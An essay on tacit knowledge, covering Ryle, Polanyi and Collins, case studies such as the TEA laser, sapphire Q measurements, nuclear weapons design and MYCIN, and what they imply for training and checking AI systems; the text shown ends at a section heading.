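# Tacit knowledge in AI systems: what can and cannot be transferred and verified

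## What tacit knowledge is

An experienced doctor looking at a lung X-ray sees an old scar and, next to it, something that needs a biopsy, while a student sees ribs and grey smudges. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that medical students struggle for weeks before they can pick out the true shapes. The doctor cannot shorten those weeks much by explaining. She can name and point to several signs, but she cannot list everything that makes one shadow worrying and its neighbour harmless, and a student who memorised her list would still misread films.

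Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in her actions or judgments but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Explicit knowledge is set down in words, formulas or diagrams that a suitably prepared reader can use. A circuit diagram, for example, is explicit for an engineer but only a pattern of lines for most other people. Some tacit knowledge could be written down, such as a recipe that a cook keeps secret, but a cyclist would not know how to write out her sense of balance.

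People who build AI systems run into tacit knowledge whenever they want a system to judge as a good practitioner does, for instance about which patient to worry over or which experiment deserves a year of work. They can give the system textbooks, but it has to learn some other way what the writers left out or could not put in. Philosophers and sociologists studied this problem in people for decades before language models existed, and they disagree about why people can't pass on this knowledge just by telling it to others.

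### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He argued against intellectualism, the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth or rule and then let it guide them.

Ryle imagined a strong chess player who passes on to a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player learns them all and can recite them on demand, and he may still play badly. The right maxim may not come to mind when he needs it. If it does, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it. An intellectualist will reply that he ought to consider the right maxim at the right moment, and Ryle's regress argument is aimed at that reply:

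1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule for the action, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something she does, and she can do it well or badly. She may pick the wrong rule, for example.
3. By the supposition, considering the rule well requires her first to consider a further rule about which rules to consider.
4. She can do that well or badly too, so she needs another rule, and another after it, without end.
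5. Nobody, then, could ever begin to act intelligently. People do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has any money and everybody hopes to borrow some.

The same problem arises in logic, in a puzzle that Ryle took from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument and understands the conclusion, but does not see that it follows. The teacher adds a premise stating that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premises of the same kind will not help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion.

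Ryle held that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he cited Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cookery. But he argued that the practice comes first. Cooks cooked well before anyone drew recipes out of their cooking. The recipes then serve learners as "banisters for toddlers", and people who have mastered the work rarely think of them. Describing a skill also takes a different talent from having it. Ryle noted that a man may know how to behave and still give poor advice, because advising requires him to abstract, to express and to impress.

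Ryle's view prevailed for a long time, but in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the position he had attacked. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing a fact: the swimmer knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes their answer to Ryle's regress argument. The argument assumes that a person must contemplate a piece of knowledge before using it, and that contemplating it is an intentional act that itself requires know-how. But somebody leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without first thinking that this will open it, though she knows that it will. If knowledge of facts can guide action automatically, the regress never starts.

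Some philosophers have tried to repair Ryle's argument. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing shows intelligence, they say, even though she did not decide to remember. Using the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent or stupid whether or not it is deliberate, so we still have to explain what guides it. *Problems with Intellectualism* criticises Stanley's later version of intellectualism, in which automatic mechanisms end the regress, and concludes that these mechanisms cannot both end it and adequately explain skilful action.

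Philosophers also dispute whether knowing facts is enough to know how to do something. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that she could swim in that way too. The beginner believes it but would still drown. Intellectualists often answer that she must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, as something to do rather than something to watch. One proposal models this on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a machine can already execute. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that they are know-how by another name.

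The dispute between Ryle and the intellectualists makes surprisingly little difference to transfer. Yuri Cath's *Intellectualism and Testimony* defends intellectualism against the objection that facts pass easily from speaker to hearer while skills do not. Bill can ride a bicycle and tells Hannah how, but she still cannot ride. Cath argues that Bill never had the fact she needs. Bill knows a way in which he can ride with his body as it is, but Hannah needs to know a way in which she can ride with her body as it is, and there is no such way until she has trained. If Bill instead tells her to open a door by entering 4359 and pulling the handle up, she then knows how, because she could already press keys and pull handles. Ryle's theory and Cath's both imply that Hannah can use the door code at once but has to practise on the bicycle. Instructions work when the learner already has the abilities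 they require, so those abilities matter as much as what the teacher can say.

### Attending from the parts to the whole

Ryle described what skilled people do, and Polanyi tried to explain why they cannot report it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A person is focally aware of what she attends to and subsidiarily aware of what she relies on to attend to it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend while relying on the set of the eyes, the gait and many other clues. Polanyi later called the clues the proximal term and the whole the distal term, and said that we always attend from the first to the second. This structure explains his best-known claim, from *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell".

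In one of his cases, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold. Fuchs recognised the man only when they showed him a film of Gold walking.

An expert cannot simply study her clues and write them down, because while she attends to them they no longer lead her to the whole. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring himself to a halt, and anyone who says the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find that it loses its meaning. Polanyi still saw some use in analysis. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which may help a trainer, but they are always incomplete, and the learner must still find the knack of combining those acts.

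Even a correct and complete-looking formula may be of no use to the person who has to act. Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a bicycle upright. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r that varies with the square of her speed v:

r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle will follow a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists obey this rule without having heard of it, and nobody learned to ride by memorizing it. An engineer, however, could build the formula into a machine.

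Polanyi also had experimental evidence. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result and then, on Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. Polanyi admitted that the experiment covers only a narrow kind of learning, but it shows how an outsider can establish that someone has knowledge she cannot state, by comparing her reactions with a record of which syllables brought the shock.

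Polanyi argued that teachers can teach these things without being able to put them fully into words. A teacher's words and pointing leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that nobody told him, and he is no better able than his teacher to tell it to the next pupil. Polanyi also held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand a text before it is of use. For example, a learner who has memorised a driving manual must still find out which lever each instruction refers to.

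### Three reasons why knowledge goes untold

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is. He began studying it in the early 1970s by looking at how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which some failed to do from published plans. He was interested in how knowledge moves around a group, and he later decided that he had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for three different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguished them by what stops people from making each kind explicit.

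Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that a newcomer needs it. For example, a chemist who always rinses a flask twice might not think to mention it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of the book, Collins called this knowledge tacit "for no deep reason". People can make it explicit a piece at a time, but they cannot easily make all of it explicit at once because each newcomer lacks different pieces.

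Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and senses, such as balance on a bicycle. It is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins counts it as explicable in principle because scientists may discover how the skill works and write that down, as with Polanyi's formula, although the cyclist still has to train. He warns against mistaking the limits of human bodies for limits on knowledge itself. On the Moon, for example, riders might fall slowly enough to steer by the formula.

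Collective tacit knowledge is a group's shared sense of what is appropriate, which a person acquires by living or working in the group. Collins's standard example is the rules for using a language. Another is riding a bicycle in traffic, where the right move depends on what drivers in that city expect of one another. This knowledge is hard to make explicit because it belongs to the society and changes with it, and because nobody has a scientific account of how individuals draw on it. Collins says that people cannot make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he accepts that an explanation could come at any time.

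Most real skills mix all three, which helps to explain why nobody had separated them. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita wanted to make a home bread machine, and Ikuko Tanaka, a member of its software team, apprenticed herself to a hotel baker in Osaka. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After about a year of trials, the engineers reproduced the motion with ribs inside the dough case, so the machine could do much of what the baker did by hand. But deciding how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes judgement that Collins classes as collective. He says the same of martial arts, where a fighter could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat but would be wrong to do so by the group's standard.

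Collective tacit knowledge is the most contested kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* traces the idea to an old philosophical habit of positing presuppositions that a whole group shares, which conflates claims about logical necessity with factual claims about groups. The paper proposes an account that is social but not collective, in which people's capacities to understand and interpret one another are enough, without a common stock of knowledge. On Collins's view, a learner must gain access to something the group holds, while on his critic's view she only needs enough interaction with individual people.

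### Talking like an expert

Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff University, distinguished two sorts of specialist. A person with contributory expertise can do the work, such as fitting central heating or running an experiment. A person with interactional expertise has learned from practitioners to talk about the work as they do, answer their questions and follow their arguments, but cannot carry it out. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may acquire interactional expertise, as may the manager of a large science project or a referee who judges a paper from a neighbouring speciality.

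Interactional expertise is largely tacit. Collins and Evans hold that a person acquires it by talking with experts and cannot get it from books alone. It requires far less use of the body than doing the work does; at the limit, a person may need only to hear and speak. The two kinds of expertise are less distinct than their definitions suggest, and *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2016) calls their relationship "ambivalent and unsatisfactory". Interactional expertise is an obvious idea to apply to a machine that can learn only from language, and Collins has an argument about how far such a machine can get.

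### The cost of writing things down

Economists have objected that a great deal of "tacit" knowledge is merely uncodified, because writing it down isn't worth the expense. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray made this case in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). To codify knowledge, somebody has to develop a vocabulary, write the document, keep it current and train readers to use it. People do this when the benefits exceed the costs. A firm opening its fortieth branch has a strong reason to write a manual, while a small workshop where everybody can ask the foreman has little.

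The three economists also described a group that knows its codebook, an agreed body of written knowledge, so well that its members no longer consult or mention it. A visitor who sees them coordinate without any document can mistakenly conclude that their knowledge is tacit.

The economists' objection works best against relational tacit knowledge, where Collins would probably agree with it. It is weaker against somatic skill. However much a team spent on describing balance, a cyclist would still have to practice, although the same money might buy a machine that balances. The objection is weakest against collective knowledge, because nobody knows what would have to be written down. Still, the economists are right that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves. Anything that makes it cheaper to question experts and to draft and update guidance will make some tacit knowledge explicit,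 and language models can do some of that drafting.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which developers train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developers score the model on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next, usually with a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

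If a language model's training text includes many radiologists' reports, any regularity that helps predict the next word in them tends to affect the model's parameters, even if no radiologist ever stated it and no developer wrote a rule for reading X-rays. The developers also cannot identify these regularities simply by inspecting the finished model.

Training on prediction alone produces a system that continues documents. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further on examples from one task or field, such as questions paired with good answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to imitate those people, or from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs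 correctly. Scoring requires recognising a good result, but not explaining how to do the task.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers often reward only the final answer, which favours reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers but does not directly require the text to describe accurately what produced them.

Collins would not call any of this knowledge, because machines do not share people's social life. Whatever we call it, we can still ask two questions about a system's performance. The first is about transfer, or whether the system comes to judge as good practitioners do, including in cases that no document describes. The second is about verification, or how anybody could find out. One can succeed without the other. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof line by line even if nobody can say how its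 author hit on the idea, so the proof can be verified without any transfer of the skill. A biopsy will often settle within days who was right about the lung X-ray. But a model might fully acquire an excellent scientist's judgement in choosing research questions, and her colleagues could wait ten years to learn whether it had.

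## How skills pass between scientists

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists pass on much of what they need to repeat an experiment by talking to one another, often beside the apparatus, and that language models currently have no access to these conversations. Much of the evidence about the scientists comes from Collins's own field studies, beginning with his study of laser builders.

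### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to run above about half an atmosphere. At higher pressures, electricity tends to arc through the gas instead of exciting it evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser's axis rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. Physicists called the device the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

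Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. They were a government defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, a second government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

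The builders could read news reports, journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Nobody Collins spoke to had made a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. One later article was unusually thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that tried to follow it first telephoned the authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

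The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. One visit was often not enough, and the builders had to go back or telephone when their laser failed. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Some of this was secrecy. The universities saw one another as competitors, and a physicist might answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. But the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers either. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one group found impossibly difficult. A second British group built a working laser with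 electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins described the best-known detail in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected by a lead to the laser's top electrode. A physicist working from the diagram naturally stood this heavy component on the bench, so the lead had to be long to reach the electrode. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser would not work. People who had spent time in a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen done there. They could copy the frame without knowing that the length of the lead mattered. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how far apart to put them.

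Anyone can now write down the instruction "keep the lead short", so this is what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge. The study covers few laboratories, and Collins chose a new experimental field where tacit knowledge would be easy to see. He also accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

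### The quality factor of sapphire

Physicists who were planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that, once struck, goes on ringing for a long time. They measure this with the quality factor, Q:

Q = πfτ

Here f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size. A team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire could reach values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. In a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, that gives a τ of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, no Western group had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, which gives a τ of less than 7 minutes. The Russians might have had better technique or better crystals, or they might have been wrong.

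To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and uses a laser to time how quickly the vibration dies away. The thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air can all drain energy from the crystal, so mistakes usually make Q look too low.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group at Glasgow University trying to match the Russian result. In 1998 members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the group tried twenty ways of suspending it without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

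The Glasgow physicists still believed him despite that reply, because they had watched him predict which changes to the apparatus would help and which would make things worse. He came back in summer 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins gives five reasons why an experimenter leaves things unsaid:

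- Concealed knowledge is a trick that the experimenter keeps to himself, or that a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience arises when two groups attend to different variables, so that one does not think to mention what the other does not know to ask. Chekhov hung his crystals on very short threads, for example, while the Glasgow group had used long ones like those in a full-sized detector.
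- Ostensive knowledge is what people can show but not describe. A Russian book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but nobody has words for the right amount. A Glasgow physicist judged it by looking at the band of grease that the thread left behind.
- Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that matter without anyone realising it. A visitor picks them up by working in the same way.
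- Uncognizable knowledge is what people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their own language. Collins thought that none of this passed from Moscow to Glasgow, since both groups already shared the broad language of science.

Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him, found that only some people had suitable skin, and began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

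They also learned how long to persist. They had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same figure, but Chekhov would go on for days, changing small details, before he believed it. Collins suggests that scientists could convey some of this in their papers by reporting how many runs the first success took and how many a new sample takes now. A reader who has failed thirty times would then know whether that is unusual. Visits were not always necessary, since in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

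### Designing nuclear weapons

A skill that passes mainly from person to person can die out even when all the documents survive. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). They argued that designers rely on judgement that nobody has written down, so after a long enough break in design and testing, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the technology.

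During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller to stay away from the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design work there was too simple, according to an article in The Independent. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that proved harder than the physicists had expected, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

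MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not think the programs captured everything. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy the explosion released. They estimated that a new designer with the right physics background took five years to become useful. One had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't.

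Other countries' attempts to copy the first American bomb support the same conclusion. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's example, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even though it could draw on more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised several objections to their own argument. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they depended on experience, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny this dependence. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce plutonium, so the dates do not show how long the design work took. The teams may simply have lacked explicit engineering knowledge rather than tacit knowledge. Anyone starting again would know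 that a bomb is possible, and could hire people with related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. A crude bomb might also need far less judgement than the compact modern weapons most interviewees had worked on.

An American experiment from the 1960s supports this last objection. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory had three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design try to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The laboratory judged their design workable, but nobody built it, and when the three proposed an experiment, experienced staff worked out the result for them. The exercise makes it hard to believe that the basic design depends on secret craft, but it did not test whether newcomers could cast the explosives or machine the metal. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) still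 includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Repairing photocopiers

Words can still be useful for passing on a skill, as the anthropologist Julian Orr found when he accompanied Xerox repair technicians on their rounds. The company gave its technicians manuals for working from an error code through a series of tests to a repair. As Orr describes in *Talking about Machines* (1996), the manuals worked for faults that their writers had foreseen, but machines also failed in ways that nobody had foreseen.

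In one such case, a copier kept reporting an error, and the prescribed repair did not fix it. The technician called in a more experienced specialist, who could not explain the fault either. The two men ran the machine repeatedly and told each other stories about other copiers that had behaved similarly. Each story gave them something to check, and eventually they found an explanation that fitted the symptoms. Technicians also swapped such stories over meals, so what one of them had learned from a difficult fault could help a colleague months later.

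A story can be written down, so little of this knowledge was tacit in any deep sense. But the listeners needed experience working on the machines to recognise which details mattered, and they could try out a suggestion on the spot.

### The experimenter's regress

A technician can see whether a copier is making good copies, and a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Success was harder to recognize in the next case Collins studied, the detection of gravitational waves. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for these waves and announced that he had found some. Other groups built detectors and found none. Collins wanted to study how the skill of building a detector spread, but he could not tell who had acquired it, because the physicists disagreed about what a working detector would show.

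Collins called the problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But they could tell whether a detector was good only by checking whether it gave the right result, and the right result depended on whether there were waves to detect. Repeating the experiment could not settle the dispute, because each side could say the other had done it badly. In Physics Today, Collins compares the way such disputes end to a social agreement.

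Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists have ways out of the circle. One is calibration, in which they feed a known signal into the apparatus and check that it responds. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Another is to check whether the result holds up under different methods. The critics analysed their data with both Weber's preferred procedure and their own, and found no waves with either. They also found that when Weber reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, he had confused the time zones and was comparing recordings made about four hours apart.

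Collins answers that calibration works only if the artificial pulse is enough like the unknown signal. Weber could reply that real waves had a different shape, which his own procedure was better at detecting. Physicists therefore have to agree that a calibration is a fair test before it can settle anything, and no further measurement forces them to agree. Collins is right that a determined opponent can always question the likeness. But the time-zone mistake counted against Weber whatever shape the waves had, so his critics had good reasons that did not assume their conclusion. Calibration and independent checks can break the circle in practice, even though they cannot compel everyone to accept the result.

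Pinch (2013) sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism behind the regress. Constructivism here is the view that scientists' agreement helps to make a result count as correct. The laser study depends on there being a fact about which lasers worked. Otherwise, Collins could not have said that the laboratories using only written sources had failed.

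### What made the transfers work

Learners who succeeded had generally been in contact with someone who had already done the work, but contact alone was often not enough. The Glasgow group's first week with Chekhov, for example, produced no high value. Contact helped most when the expert and the learner were at the same apparatus, where the expert could correct mistakes the learner would not have known to ask about. The learner could then try again and see whether the result improved. Similarly, a builder with four contradictory theories of his laser could still help others make one because they could all see whether it fired.

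The weapons designers had to work without such a test for about three years from 1958, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. Some of the people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed remembered colleagues coming to trust their computer programs more during that time, especially as senior staff left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated how much the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would affect ageing weapons.

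## Turning expert judgement into written rules

The Glasgow physicists learned from Chekhov by working next to him. A computer in the 1970s could not learn this way, so programmers who wanted it to judge like a specialist first had to put the specialist's knowledge into words. They interviewed her, rewrote her answers as rules and had the computer apply them to new cases. Such a program is called an expert system. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics.

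### How MYCIN worked

A doctor treating a serious infection often has to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN asked the doctor questions about the patient, worked out which organisms were likely enough to need treatment, and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules, several of which Shortliffe prints in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under one rule, if the organism's identity is not certain but it is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The rule rates the strength of this evidence at 0.8. MYCIN began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

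MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked up the rules that could lead to a conclusion about the organism and checked their conditions. If it lacked the information for a condition, it tried other rules that could supply it, or asked the doctor. The doctor could ask why a question mattered, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

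Specialists did not write the program themselves. A "knowledge engineer" learned enough medicine to ask sensible questions and turned the answers into rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the project's own history, describes the cycle that the two of them went through:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer makes the changes.
3. The engineer runs old cases again to check that the program still handles them correctly.
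4. If it does not, the two discuss the problem and go back to the beginning.
5. The expert tries the program on new cases until something goes wrong.
6. They stop once a substantial number of new cases have gone well, and otherwise start again.

For each new rule, the program asked how certain the conclusion was on a scale of 1 to 10. An answer of 9 became a certainty factor of 0.9. Certainty factors ran from −1, for the strongest evidence against a conclusion, to +1, for the strongest evidence in favour. The engineers wanted the expert to say how much more strongly she would believe a conclusion h after learning the evidence e. For evidence in favour, this corresponds roughly to:

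CF = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

Here P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. If a doctor thought a bacterium 20% likely before a test result and 60% likely after it, the certainty factor would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN added the second factor to the first after shrinking it by the doubt that remained:

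CF = CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁)

In MYCIN, two rules that each supported streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.1 gave a combined factor of 0.19. The threshold was 0.2, so those two rules alone would not put streptococcus on the list of organisms to consider.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the same history, reports the builders' later conclusion that these numbers combined the likelihood of a disease with the danger of failing to treat it. The builders would have liked to ask about the two separately, but this required more precision than the specialists were "willing or able to supply". It hardly mattered whether a rule had a factor of 0.7 or 0.8, and four or five grades of certainty would have been enough.

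### MYCIN against the specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested whether MYCIN's rules produced good medical judgement. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a more junior specialist, a hospital resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated them all without knowing who had written which, or that one set came from a computer.

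The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. The resident got 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the student failed to in three of the ten cases.

Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings. The study therefore supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

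The summaries made the task easier because somebody had already examined the patients and decided what was worth recording, which can depend on tacit knowledge. One summary mentioned purpura, a purple rash that pointed to a particular bacterium. Yu and colleagues point out that MYCIN would have covered that bacterium anyway because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. Still, the study tested only how the program reasoned from recorded findings, so it never had to examine a patient and notice a rash.

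### Why doctors did not use it

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the project's history, explains that most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Anyone who wanted advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. A consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Two of the medical specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in building something new.

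MYCIN's developers stopped working on its rules in 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections and the rules were badly out of date. A specialist who keeps practising learns of such changes from journals and colleagues, but written rules stay current only if somebody updates them.

The team's next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic manage chemotherapy. It replaced a form they had to fill in anyway, and took them five to seven minutes. Its builders had an easier start because the clinic's treatment plans were already written down in detail, but they still needed the cancer specialists to say what to do in unusual cases.

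### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

While building an earlier system, DENDRAL, the Stanford group had noticed that the slowest part was getting specialist knowledge into the program, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Engineering* gives several causes. The engineer knows much less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too crude for solving hard problems. The group had also hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts could not choose a certainty factor until they had seen similar rules, and some needed to know how the program would use a rule before they could write it.

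The group had further trouble when it tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put this reason into the program, so it could not supply it to students. A student who has learned only the rule cannot judge what to do if a child is dangerously ill and the alternatives are worse.

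Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and hesitantly that they had clearly not been reasoning that way in practice. The rules did not explain the order in which a good doctor investigates, either. In MYCIN, a question about alcoholism might come before one about steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule earlier.

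As a young researcher, Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than ten years later, he wrote that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The rules described some of what the doctors could do, and a reader needed medical knowledge to use them well.

### Dreyfus's explanation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought engineers had trouble extracting experts' rules because experts mostly do not use any. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people move from novice to expert in five stages. A learner driver follows rules such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, she starts to use cues that nobody defined for her, like the sound of the engine. She then learns to set priorities, and later to see at once what matters. At the expert stage, she usually also sees at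 once what to do, because the situation resembles others she has met.

The Dreyfus brothers argued that if an engineer presses this driver for her rules, she will go back to the ones she learned as a beginner. A system built from those rules will drive like a fast and tireless beginner. When it makes mistakes, the engineer will ask for more rules, and she will invent some to account for what she did. On this view, no amount of interviewing can remove the bottleneck.

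MYCIN is a problem for this argument because its rules did as well as Stanford's specialists on ten hard cases. Dreyfus's account still fits the doctors who could not justify their own rules, although they could state them. It also fits the test itself, in which people made the observations and MYCIN applied its rules to them. Rules seem to work best when the relevant facts are few, already have names and can be given to the program in words. Meningitis treatment met these conditions better than driving does, and specialists had also spent decades writing about it.

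### Polanyi's paradox and the labour market

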